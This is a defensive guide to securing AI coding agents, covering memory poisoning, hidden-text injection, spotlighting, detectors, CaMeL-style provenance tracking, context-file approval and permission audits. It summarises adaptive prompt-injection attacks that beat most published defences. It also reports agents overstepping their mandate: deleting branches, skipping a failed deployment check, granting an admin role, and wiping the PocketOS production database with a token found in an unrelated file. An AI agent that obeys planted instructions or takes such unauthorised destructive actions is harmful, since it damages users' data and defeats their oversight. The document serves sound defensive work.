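The simplest control is to turn memory off for projects that don't need it, which Claude Code allows through a setting. Developers then have to repeat some corrections, but they can put the important ones in the context file, where colleagues can review them.

If memory stays on, a person should approve each note before it takes effect. Claude Code displays a message about its notes only after it has written them. A team can use a hook to block the agent's writes to the memory folder, ask the agent to list proposed notes at the end of a task, and have the developer save the useful ones. The hook has to cover shell commands as well as the editing tool, since either can change a file. Reviewing notes takes a little time after every task, and developers may start approving them without reading them.

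*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* proposes a stricter version, in which the harness keeps untrusted candidate notes separate and controls which ones move into trusted memory. Trusted notes must also follow a fixed structure and have little authority. This limits what a bad note can do, but the paper acknowledges that such notes can express less than free text.

Each note should also record its source, such as a file, a web address or the person who gave the instruction. *SuperLocalMemory* argues that without this information, an agent cannot detect outside content that was saved as trusted memory. Anthropic documents two fields for Claude Code's notes, the type of note and the time of the last write, so a team would have to add the source itself. Ideally, the harness would fill it in, because a model could wrongly attribute a web page's advice to the user. The developer could instead add it when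 approving each note, though this takes more work. The source is best recorded straight away, because Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes, and there may then be no record of what the agent was reading when it wrote one.

Automated checks can reduce the work, though they sometimes reject good notes. Bhowmik tested four defences on ordinary conversations with no attacks. Together they used 4.5 per cent more tokens, and none caused a detectable loss of accuracy. However, a filter that checked notes as the agent retrieved them withheld at least one note for 14.9 per cent of questions. A blind audit found a good reason for only two of 50 sampled removals. The source check caused no problems, but only because the test treated every message as coming from the user. A coding agent gets most of its text from tools, so a source check would have far more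 to block. The study also used only one small model and chat data, and did not measure how well the defences protect against attacks.

### Separate notes by project and give them an end date

Notes from one project should not load in another. Claude Code separates them by repository, but all the subfolders of a repository share one memory. In a company with a single large repository, a note from work on the billing code can load while the same developer works on the website. Personal context files also apply to every project on the machine, so project rules don't belong there. When notes are kept separate, the agent has to relearn the same lessons in each project.

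Claude Code keeps its notes until the user or the agent edits or deletes them. The time of the last write shows how old a note is, but not whether it is still true. A team can add an end date to each note and run a small script that moves expired notes out of the folder and removes their lines from the index. A note about a workaround for a broken server might expire after a week, and one about a preference for a certain test program after a year. Some useful notes will expire too, and someone will have to renew them.

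### Review changes to memory like changes to code

Gadgil and colleagues recommend explicit review of changes to context files and other files that govern the agent's behaviour. For a committed CLAUDE.md, a team can require the file owner's approval in the usual pull request. Auto memory stays on one machine, so it needs a separate review process. A developer can keep the folder under version control in a private repository and review the changes weekly.

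The reviewer should check where each new note came from, whether it was meant to be temporary, and whether it is an instruction or a fact. "The tests need a local database" is easy to check and does little harm if it is wrong. An instruction to change the database without asking is much more dangerous, and that kind of permission doesn't belong in memory. Claude Code can also audit instruction files for outdated or conflicting rules, but Anthropic doesn't list auto memory among the files covered by default. Weekly review takes each developer some time, and a bad note can still influence the agent for several days before anyone reads it.

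### Restore a clean copy after an incident

A memory entry added by a malicious skill can remain after the user deletes the skill, much like the malware's hooks in Claude Code's settings. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) adds that the agent cannot tell such an entry from one the user wrote.

Asking the agent to clean up its own memory is unreliable. Chen and colleagues tested this on two assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes, using four memory systems and three models. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86 per cent of successfully poisoned cases, but they did this and kept all the required legitimate notes in only 56 per cent. Results varied widely between combinations. With GPT-5.5 and each assistant's built-in memory, the agents did both in 88 per cent of cases on OpenClaw and 51 per cent on Hermes. The researchers ran each case only once per combination,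 so small differences between combinations mean little.

A saved copy from before the incident avoids this problem:

1. Stop the agent's sessions and keep a copy of the affected memory for the investigation.
2. Restore the last copy that predates the incident.
3. Compare the two copies, and put back only those newer notes whose source someone can confirm.
4. Check the context files, settings, hooks and any code the agent has written since the incident, because the instruction may have spread there.
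5. Start a new session and check which instruction files the harness loads.

Backups of a few text files cost almost nothing to store, but the team has to make them before the incident and repeat the recovery on every affected machine. Most of the work is in the third and fourth steps. If nobody can work out when the incident began, starting again with an empty memory is safer. The agent can relearn the project from its code, and the developers can re-enter the preferences and decisions they still need.

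## Clean and separate untrusted text before the model acts on it

Even after a bad note is deleted from memory, the agent can read the same instruction again on the page it came from. In context sanitisation, the harness removes, marks or isolates untrusted text as it arrives, before the model can act on it. The simplest methods take an afternoon to set up and stop only careless attacks. The strongest methods keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions, which also prevents some of the work people want a coding agent to do.

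### Strip what a person cannot see

A reviewer cannot catch an instruction that their editor does not display. OWASP lists two groups of Unicode characters to look for. Bidirectional controls (U+202A to U+202E and U+2066 to U+2069) change the order in which text appears on the screen, and zero-width characters (U+200B, U+200C, U+200D and U+FEFF) take up no space. Unicode has other invisible characters, so a cleaning step should cover more than this list. Markup can also hide text. For example, GitHub does not display HTML comments, but an agent that fetches the raw text of an issue receives them.

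A basic cleaner works like this:

1. Convert the page or ticket to the text a person would see, without comments or hidden elements.
2. Search that text for invisible and bidirectional characters.
3. Remove them from prose. In source code, leave the file alone and report where they are.
4. Log each removal, so that someone can find out who put the characters there.

Source code needs the exception because some of these characters have legitimate uses. Persian text and many emoji contain zero-width characters, and removing them from a translation file would damage the text the product displays. If the harness alters the text an agent reads, an agent that edits by quoting the passage to replace may also fail to find that passage in the file.

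The best place to start is the build pipeline, where strangers write much of what the agent reads. OWASP recommends cleaning the title, description, comments and code changes of a pull request before an agent in the pipeline processes them. Cleaning takes few resources and doesn't depend on a model's judgement, but it doesn't remove instructions written in plain view. For example, it would not have removed the malicious setup steps that 15 people failed to notice in the README test.

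### Mark text as untrusted

The harness can also tell the model which parts of the context to distrust. In spotlighting, it adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text and explains them in the system prompt. One version puts a random marker, new for each session, before and after every tool result and tells the model that anything in between is data. Because the marker is random, an attacker cannot include it in the planted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the developer's request after the untrusted text, so that the last instruction in the context is the developer's.

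Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested both methods on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while some of the text they read contains planted instructions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the benchmark's fixed attack succeeded in 28 per cent of cases against spotlighting and 21 per cent against sandwiching, compared with 30 per cent with no defence. The researchers then tried an adaptive attack, in which one model wrote a planted passage, the defended agent read it during a task, and a second model scored how close the attack had come to succeeding. The first model used the score to improve the passage, for up to 800 attempts. Success rose to 99 per cent against spotlighting and 95 per cent against sandwiching. The search needed a median of 14 attempts to succeed against either method, and 13 with no defence.

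Successful passages often presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to take before it could finish the user's task. Repeating the user's request does not help, because the step appears to serve that request. This result fits Ye and colleagues' finding that phrasing affected the role a model assigned to text more than role markers did.

Marking also depends on the harness applying the right label. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) found that messages planted in group chats succeeded in every case against OpenClaw, with each of five models. The harness labelled any group member's messages as coming from the user. An auditor can check for this by sending a harmless test message through each source and looking at the role it receives in the assembled context.

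Spotlighting often has little effect on how well a model works. Gemini completed 75 per cent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with it and 74 per cent without. But Llama 3.3 70B fell from 57 to 39 per cent, so a team should test spotlighting on its own model before leaving it on.

### Screen text with a detector

A detector is a separate program that checks whether a passage looks like an injection. The simplest detectors match patterns, such as a request to ignore earlier instructions. Many others are small language models trained on both known attacks and harmless text. The harness sends each tool result to the detector, which returns a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the harness deletes the passage, withholds the whole result or passes it on with a warning.

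MELON, a defence from 2025, runs the agent twice. The first run is normal, and MELON records the tool calls. The second uses the same tool outputs but replaces the user's request with a request to summarise them. If the second run produces one of the same tool calls, text in the tool outputs probably caused it, since summarising them didn't require that action. Nasr and colleagues beat this defence with planted text that triggered the action only in the first run. On Llama 3.3 70B, their search succeeded in 76 per cent of cases without information about the defence and in 95 per cent with information about how MELON worked.

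Zhao and colleagues report a much better result for a pattern-matching filter combined with a check on every tool call. Across 169 attacks on an agent running GPT-5.3-Codex, the success rate fell from 27.2 per cent to zero. On ordinary tasks, the defence interrupted only nine of 899 tool calls. But the defence relied mainly on the tool-call check for enforcement, and the researchers had written that check's rules for the attacks in their own benchmark. They say they are not making a general safety claim, and the result does not show how well the filter would work alone.

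Detectors are fundamentally limited because an injection can look like ordinary work. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections contained nothing obviously harmful, so a detector could catch them only by flagging many more harmless passages. The problem is worse in coding, because setup guides, bug reports and review comments consist largely of legitimate instructions.

### Count the false alarms

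A false-positive rate of 1 per cent produces an average of 500 × 0.01 = 5 false alarms over a long session with 500 harmless tool results. The chance of a session without any is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. If the harness stops to ask the developer each time, it interrupts them five times. If it deletes the flagged text instead, the agent works without those five pieces of text and may not know they are missing. Averaging one false alarm in ten such sessions would require a rate of 0.02 per cent.

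Most of an injection detector's alarms will be false because real injections are rare. Suppose one tool result in 10,000 contains an injection, and the detector catches 90 per cent of injections and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean results. For every 10,000 results, a team gets about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 real ones. Developers will soon stop checking the alarms if about 99 in 100 are false.

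False alarms tend to cluster, though these averages assume they occur at random. A project that builds security tools, or one whose documentation discusses prompt injection, may set off the detector every time the agent opens certain files. A team should therefore measure the rate on its own repositories, using a few thousand harmless tool results. *CodeIPI* (2026), a test for coding agents, reports no false positives, but it has only ten harmless samples, too few to estimate the rate reliably. A detector that wrongly flags one passage in ten would still raise no false alarms on ten samples about a third of the time.

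### Anthropic's input probe

In Claude Code's auto mode, a probe on Anthropic's servers scans tool results before they enter the agent's context. The scan covers file reads, web pages, shell output and responses from outside tools. If the content looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the model still receives the whole result, but the probe adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and keep to what the user asked for.

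This makes false alarms much less disruptive, since the agent can keep using a harmless file that the probe has flagged. But a correct alarm protects the user only if the model acts on the warning. Anthropic therefore pairs the probe with a classifier that reviews the agent's actions and never receives tool results, so planted text cannot reach it directly. An attacker would have to get past both, which Anthropic considers significantly harder than getting past either one. That is plausible, but the company gives error rates only for the classifier, so it is unclear how much the probe adds.

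Anthropic's list of what the probe scans includes only tool outputs, so the probe may not scan context files. Anyone relying on it should assume that a planted CLAUDE.md can reach the model without a warning.

### Train the model to rank instructions by source

A developer cannot retrain a commercial model, but can choose one whose maker has trained it to give some sources more authority than others. StruQ, from 2024, was an early attempt. It put the request and the data in separate parts of the prompt, and trained the model to follow instructions only in the first part. SecAlign trained the model on pairs of answers:

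1. Take an ordinary request with a document attached, and insert an unrelated instruction into the document.
2. Write one answer that carries out the request and another that follows the inserted instruction.
3. Train the model to prefer the first answer to the second, and repeat with many examples.

Both methods did well against the kinds of attack used in their training. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, had a reported attack success rate of 2 per cent on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues raised it to 96 per cent with their adaptive search. Against StruQ, they used an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success). It succeeded in every case they tried, mostly by imitating the style of system instructions.

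Newer work has not settled whether training can do better. *RAISED* (2026) uses self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, and claims robustness only to attacks that do not adapt to the defended model. It also tested an adaptive attack, but for most combinations of model and defence, the attack never had a success to learn from. The paper rightly does not count this as evidence of robustness, because a search can fail through bad luck or poor settings. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) targets adaptive attacks by having the model reason about whether an instruction fits the task. In its tests on Llama 3.1 8B, every type of defence did worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones.

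### What happened when attackers adapted

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences. Two dealt with jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden output from a model. Most of the 12 were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The table gives percentages for the defences that were added to an existing model and tested on AgentDojo. The first column of figures gives the share of the benchmark's ordinary tasks that the agent completed, and the attack columns cover 80 scenarios.

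| Defence | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 75 | 28 | 99 | 47 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73 | 21 | 95 | 69 |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72 | 26 | 94 | 75 |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59 | 28 | 90 | 56 |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39 | 15 | 90 | 81 |
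| PIGuard (detector) | 39 | 0 | 71 | 49 |
| MELON | 58 | 0 | 89 | 71 |

PIGuard resisted the adaptive attack best on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only about half as many tasks. PromptGuard barely reduced the agent's usefulness but gave almost no protection. The researchers doubt that the stronger detectors would keep their advantage if tuned to raise fewer false alarms. The Protect AI figures exclude some attacks that were impossible because the detector had redacted the secret the attacker wanted.

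Tests with fixed attacks can mislead, as the results for GPT-5 Mini show. The fixed attack never succeeded against it, even with no added defence, so that test could not have distinguished a good defence from a useless one. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75 per cent of cases.

People did even better than the automated search. More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes, and together they succeeded in every scenario they attempted. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of the 29 scenarios that both had tried.

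Other studies also found that attackers can bypass defences. Zhan, Fang and colleagues, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had already bypassed eight defences, with success rates above 50 per cent. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, found leading defences still vulnerable across 13 benchmarks, using an attacker that could only send queries and observe the outputs. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes how coding assistants such as Claude Code read a defence's source code, found its hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50 to 60 per cent.

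These studies give the attacker many attempts, and more attempts make success more likely. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found that the most robust model it tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66 per cent at the full budget. More capable attacking models also succeeded more often. Current models have not solved the problem, but an attacker with one chance will usually fail against the best of them. However, an attacker targeting a coding agent can often buy the same product and practise on their own copy. A project's private rules and tools help somewhat by making that practice less exact.

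*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used more than 20,000 adaptive attacks to try to extract secrets from models in nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When a filter in ordinary application code checked each response before the user received it, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. This result favours defences that ordinary software enforces, although a filter on a coding agent's replies would not catch a secret sent out through a shell command.

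### Reduce text to fixed fields

Software can enforce a limit on what untrusted text is able to express. If the agent needs only a few facts from an error report, the harness can extract those facts and discard the rest:

1. Before reading anything, define the fields and the values each may take.
2. Extract the fields, preferably with an ordinary parser if the source already has a fixed format.
3. Check each value, and reject any that doesn't fit.
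4. Pass only the valid values to the agent.

For an error report, the fields might be the type of error from a known list, a file that exists in the repository, a line number and a count of occurrences. Restricting the report to these fields would have kept the repair advice in Tenet Security's false Sentry reports from reaching the agent. An attacker could still waste the agent's time by submitting a valid but false file name, but could not use it to tell the agent to run a command.

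Reducing untrusted text to fixed fields loses detail. The wording of an error message often explains the fault, and the most useful part of a bug report may be a paragraph about what the customer was trying to do. Fixed fields therefore work better for sorting and routing tickets than for resolving them.

### Let a model without tools do the reading

A parser is not enough when the useful facts are in prose. For this case, Simon Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023, in which one model has the tools and never reads untrusted text, while a second model reads that text but has no tools. If the second model follows an injected instruction, it cannot directly trigger any action.

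The reader's answer is still untrusted. If the harness pasted a summary into the first model's context, the summary could include the planted instruction. So the harness stores the answer as a named value, such as "summary 1", and the first model refers to it by name without receiving its contents. For example, the first model can have the harness show summary 1 to the developer.

This protects the choice of actions but not the values they use. A line planted in an email can't make the agent send a message it hadn't planned, but it could make the reader return the attacker's address as the recipient's. The agent would then send the planned message to the attacker.

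### Track where each value came from

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, adds protection for the values. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a program for the task in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program. Where it needs a fact from untrusted text, it calls a reading model that has no tools.
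3. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with who may read it. Tags stay attached when the program uses one value to compute another.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the call's inputs against a security policy and blocks any call that breaks it.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which an agent replies to an email. The reading model extracts the sender's address, and the program sends a reply there. An instruction planted in the email cannot change the reply's subject or body, because the program supplies both. The address keeps its untrusted tag until the policy check. A policy could allow a routine reply to such an address but block one with a private file attached.

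A developer might ask the agent to copy a port number from a supplier's setup page into a settings file. The planning model writes a program that fetches the page, has the reader extract a whole number, and saves the number to one named file. The page could supply the wrong number, but it could not add a command to the program.

Sources disagree about how much this reduces an agent's usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests because its plan does not depend on the planted text, so their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios. They add that such defences suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. Both accounts are believable, because a planner can write down the steps of many office tasks in advance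 but usually can't do so for debugging. When debugging, the agent runs the tests, reads the failures and chooses what to do next, so the text it reads has to influence its actions. Willison quotes a 2025 paper on secure design patterns that openly accepts this loss of usefulness, proposing patterns that prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks".

A team can still use this design for tasks such as labelling new issues or updating version numbers, and run open-ended debugging in a session without secrets or network access. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) presents CaMeL as a complement to sandboxing. If a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent email data out, whereas CaMeL can check where the data in each message came from. The paper also warns that Python's features, even in restricted form, make it hard to prove in advance that a program leaks nothing.

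The protection can also fail between agents. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a database agent retrieves text with a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent passes the text to an email agent. The first two agents treat the text as untrusted data, but the email agent's planning model receives it as part of its request, so the instruction can change the plan. Agents have to pass the tags along with the text.

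Nobody has shown how well such systems withstand a determined adaptive attack. In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* described this as an open question and proposed a test in which the attacker knows the policy, tries to forge the tags and tries to trick the person who approves exceptions. Researchers are also still working on alternatives. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues present a system that enforces policies based on the origin of text.

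### Context files are meant to be obeyed

All these methods assume that the agent can do its job without taking instructions from the text. That is true of most web pages, but the purpose of AGENTS.md is to instruct the agent. A filter that removed every instruction from the file would leave it useless, and marking it as data would mean telling the model to ignore the team's own rules. Training a model to rank sources doesn't help much either, at least in Codex, where the harness gives context files the same rank as the developer's request.

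The harness can instead decide by who approved the file. OWASP advises teams to treat these files as security-critical configuration, and a script that starts the agent can enforce the owner's approval:

1. When the owner approves a context file, record its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. Store the approved hashes where the agent cannot write.
3. Before each session, find every context file the agent could load, including those in subfolders, and compare the hashes.
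4. If a file is new or different, show the developer the change and don't start the agent until the owner has approved it.
5. Check again after the session, because the agent or a dependency may have changed a file while it ran.

A hash check would stop a file that a website had dropped into the folder, but it doesn't show whether an approved rule is wise. The person who approves the file should look for lines that weaken security controls, disable safety features or tell the agent to ignore certain files. They should also look for outdated rules, which will still match their hashes.

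*RepoGuardBench*, a benchmark from 2026, suggests this review is worth the effort. It gave agents 94 programming tasks, with harmless stand-ins for attacks planted in READMEs, issues, code comments, test logs and rule files. In 2,340 runs with four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder and eight lightweight defences, code comments and rule files were the riskiest places. The smallest model never attempted the planted action, while the three larger ones attempted it in 22, 58 and 83 per cent of matched runs. The smallest may have lacked the skill to follow the instructions. These are old models that run on a local machine, so the trend may not hold for the largest commercial ones. Defences that cleaned the context failed in different ways from those that checked actions, and none of the five main defences was clearly better than the others at preserving usefulness.

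Even under the strictest sandbox, 2.1 per cent of the planted actions succeeded. In most of these cases, the agent followed an instruction in a rule file to delete tests. The sandbox restricted which files the agent could change, but it allowed edits to the tests. A build check that flags deleted tests for a person to review would catch this, whether the rule came from an attacker or from a colleague who wanted to get rid of a failing test.

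## Count what the agent is already allowed to do

An agent's effective authority is everything it could do with its account, credentials and tools, whether or not anyone meant to allow it. Permission to edit a project's tests, for example, includes permission to delete them, which is easy to overlook when granting it.

The auditor needs two lists. One covers everything the agent can reach, and the other covers the part it can use without asking anyone.

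### List what the agent can reach

| What to list | Where to look | What people often miss |
|---|---|---|
| Readable files | The account's file permissions and the harness's read settings | The home directory and other projects |
| Writable files | The same places, plus any extra folders in the harness's settings | Scripts that another program will run later |
| Stored credentials | Configuration folders, environment variables, .env files | Tokens left in unrelated projects |
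| Cloud roles | The provider's console, for each credential and for the machine itself | The power to grant roles to others |
| Network access | The harness's list of domains, and the firewall | Web tools that the sandbox doesn't cover |
| MCP tools | Each connected server, and the account it logs in with | Tools that can write or delete |
| Saved rules | Every settings file the harness loads | Rules from earlier sessions |

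Default read permissions are broad. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and even when it is on, shell commands can read almost the whole computer. Anthropic warns that this includes credential files, and the sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to block. According to Cursor's *Run modes*, its agent can also read files outside the workspace without approval by default. Codex has stricter defaults. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a default sandbox that blocks network access and lets commands write only to the current workspace and temporary folders.

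Settings pages can be wrong or out of date, so the auditor should also test the limits. The auditor can ask the agent to try listing a credentials folder, saving a file outside the project and connecting to an unapproved address. In Claude Code, the agent has to run these commands itself, because commands a developer types into the session usually run outside the sandbox.

The auditor should check with the issuing service what each credential permits. Deleting every saved key on a cloud machine may not remove the agent's access, because programs can often request temporary credentials from the provider's metadata service and act under the machine's own role. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists such requests among the actions that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks by default. The classifier doesn't review commands in Manual mode, where the developer approves them, or in sessions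 that bypass permission checks, so the auditor should still list the machine's role.

MCP servers and hooks can also act outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, those that run on the developer's machine have the user's full access. Codex always asks for approval before calling a tool labelled as destructive, but that label comes from the tool. The auditor should therefore check each server for tools that can delete or overwrite data but aren't labelled as destructive.

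### Work out which actions run without asking

Let S be the actions the sandbox permits without a prompt, and R the actions that match at least one allow rule. An action runs without approval if it is in either set, so the approval-free set is A = S ∪ R. R should include the harness's built-in permissions, such as the read-only commands that Claude Code always runs without a prompt. Rules that deny an action or require a prompt take precedence over allow rules, so the auditor subtracts whatever they match.

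An allow rule can also remove the sandbox's limits. Codex runs a command outside the sandbox if it matches an allow rule, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. Cursor does the same for commands on its allowlist. Claude Code can retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and a matching allow rule approves the retry. A developer who adds a rule to avoid a prompt may therefore also give that command unrestricted access to files and the network. OpenAI does this deliberately for its own engineers, but the rules shown in its *Running Codex safely* are narrow, such as one for viewing and listing pull requests.

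The rules may be in several places. *When Answering Is Administering*, a paper from November 2026, explains that Claude Code combines rules from an administrator's settings, the user's settings, two files in the project and the current session. The paper also describes third-party tools that relay permission prompts to a phone or chat. A reply through one of these tools can change the saved rules or the permission mode as well as answer the prompt, so the tools belong in the audit.

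Claude Code's /permissions command lists every rule and the file it came from. When a developer chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code normally saves the rule for the whole repository. Codex saves it in the user's home directory, so it can apply in other projects. Codex also has a command that shows which rules match a given command, so an auditor can check dangerous commands without running them.

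Which commands run without approval also depends on the mode. Claude Code's "accept edits" mode also runs commands that delete or move files in the project without asking. When permission checks are bypassed, nearly everything runs and allow rules make no difference, but deny rules still apply. Auto mode, now the default for interactive terminal sessions, suspends allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code and has a classifier review those commands instead. Those rules take effect again when the developer leaves auto mode, so an audit done only in that mode would miss them.

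### Why a rule for Python allows almost anything

Suppose a developer allows any Python command because the agent keeps asking to run small scripts. The rule works like this:

1. The agent puts some Python code in a file or directly on the command line.
2. The harness checks the text of the command, finds that it starts with "python", and runs it.
3. The code opens files, connects to the internet or starts other programs, using the developer's account.

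The harness makes its decision at step 2 and does not check what happens at step 3. A rule against reading a credentials file stops the agent's file-reading tool, but Anthropic notes that it doesn't stop a Python or Node (JavaScript) script that opens the file itself. A rule that allows any Python or Node command therefore permits almost anything the account can do, unless a sandbox restricts the script.

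*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) includes a Claude Code settings file that, according to the accompanying guide, blocks all web access. The settings deny the built-in web tools and the download programs curl and wget, but they also allow every shell command, so a short Python script could request a web page without matching any deny rule. The settings also turn on the sandbox, which restricts the network. However, under the rules Anthropic now documents, allowing every command also approves retries outside the sandbox.

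Common utilities can have the same power. The find program searches for files, but it can also delete them or run another program on each file it finds. Git, which developers use to save and share changes, has an option that makes it run a program of the caller's choice, and a rule that allows any git command also allows that option. Programs such as npx and docker exec exist to run other programs. Anthropic has closed some of these gaps. In Manual mode, for example, Claude Code now prompts the developer before running a find command that deletes files or runs a program, even if a rule allows any use of find.

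For each rule, the auditor should check whether the agent can supply code that the allowed program will run, either on the command line or in a file. Even a rule that allows only a single test command lets the agent run its own code if it can edit the tests. Such a rule may still be worth having, because an agent that can't run tests is much less useful, but the auditor should record it as permission to run code.

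### How common broad rules are

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had manually created a shell allow rule. 5 per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which Anthropic considers essentially the same in practice. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

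Anthropic does not specify whether the 5 and 43 per cent are shares of all active users or only of those with a shell rule. If they are shares of all active users, 48 per cent had given the agent nearly unrestricted shell access, which is almost everyone with a rule. If they are shares of those with a rule, the figure is 0.495 × 48, or about 24 per cent of active users. The first reading fits the 49.5 per cent total better, but the practice is common under either reading.

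In January, the security company UpGuard (2026) published an analysis of the permission rules in 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories. The table shows how many files allowed the agent to run each program with any arguments.

| Program | Share of files, per cent | What the program can do |
|---|---|---|
| find | 29.0 | Search for files, delete them or run other programs |
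| rm | 22.2 | Delete files permanently |
| curl | 21.3 | Download files from, or send data to, any address |
| git push | 19.7 | Publish changes to a shared repository |
| Python | 14.5 | Run any Python code |
| Node | 14.4 | Run any JavaScript code |
| sed | 8.2 | Edit text and write files |
| awk | 5.1 | Process text and run other programs |
| bash | 2.6 | Run any shell command |

Between 14.5 and 28.9 per cent of UpGuard's files allowed any Python command or any Node command, depending on how many allowed both. This is well below the higher reading of Anthropic's figures, but UpGuard counted project files and Anthropic counted users. A developer with ten projects may have a broad rule in only one of them. UpGuard's files also don't include rules in the user's personal settings.

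The sample isn't representative either. Developers normally keep these files out of shared repositories, so those who publish them may be less careful than average or working mostly on hobby projects. UpGuard also has a commercial interest in showing that developers take risks, and Anthropic was promoting auto mode as a replacement for manual approval. Even so, strikingly few of UpGuard's files (1.1 per cent) contained any deny rules.

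Some of these figures will have changed. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August, which should reduce the share of sessions that start with checks bypassed. But developers who had already set a different default kept it, and the broad rules remain in their settings files.

### Damage without an attacker

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) defines a user's effective mandate as the scope of action a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised. The mandate changes with every request, while the agent's effective authority usually stays the same. For example, an agent allowed to delete any branch still has that permission when a developer asks it to correct a spelling mistake.

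Several incidents at Anthropic happened in this gap. Besides the agent that deleted branches on a shared server, Anthropic describes one that uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster and another that tried to change the structure of a production database. It attributes all three to overeager behaviour. In another case, a deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried with an option that skipped it.

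Auto mode blocked some later attempts, including one by an agent that was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The agent presumably had permission to grant that role, since otherwise there would have been little to block. The audit should therefore cover the roles the agent can grant as well as those it already holds.

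PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, had a more serious incident in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, said a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. The agent was working on a staging system, a copy used for testing, when it found that its credentials didn't match. According to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*, it then found a token for Railway, the company's hosting provider, in an unrelated file. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume holding the production data.

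The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* reports that the company hadn't realised the token allowed the deletion. It adds that the data was eventually recovered, and that some details deserve caution because they come from the chatbot's own account. The main lesson doesn't depend on those details. The agent could read the file, the token could delete the volume, and the network allowed the request. Checking the token's permissions with Railway would have revealed the danger, but an audit of Cursor's settings alone would probably have missed it.

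Tests suggest that overeager actions are fairly common. *SNARE* (2026) gave harmless tasks to 20 combinations of agent and model, and about 19.5 per cent of the tasks led to unauthorised actions. *SNARE* built its tasks around 24 known kinds of overeager behaviour, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can complete its task and still cause damage through unauthorised actions, because users rarely list off-limits actions. A more capable model would not necessarily solve this, since it would still have to guess what the user meant to authorise.

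### Why developers grant too much

Many developers grant broad permissions to avoid interruptions. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer explains why he allows every shell command. He acknowledges that this includes production deployments, but says Claude Code doesn't deploy unless he explicitly asks. Relying on that may work for a long time, but it offers no protection when an agent misunderstands a request or follows a planted instruction. Still, his choice is understandable, since users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts anyway.

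Rule syntax also causes mistakes. In Claude Code, `Bash(ls *)` allows the `ls` command, which lists files, but `Bash(ls*)`, without the space, also allows any other program whose name starts with "ls". A file path that starts with a single slash looks absolute, but Claude Code interprets it relative to a folder that depends on which settings file contains the rule. Claude Code also accepts Write rules that name a path, but it checks only Edit rules for file changes, so a Write rule meant to protect a folder has no effect.

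The interface can also mislead people about what the agent is allowed to do. A user on Cursor's forum reported in *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled* that the allowlist appeared active in Auto-Run in Sandbox mode but had no effect. With an empty list, every command seemed to need approval, but commands ran immediately. This is only one report, and later versions may behave differently, but an auditor can check in a minute by asking the agent to run a harmless command that isn't on the list.

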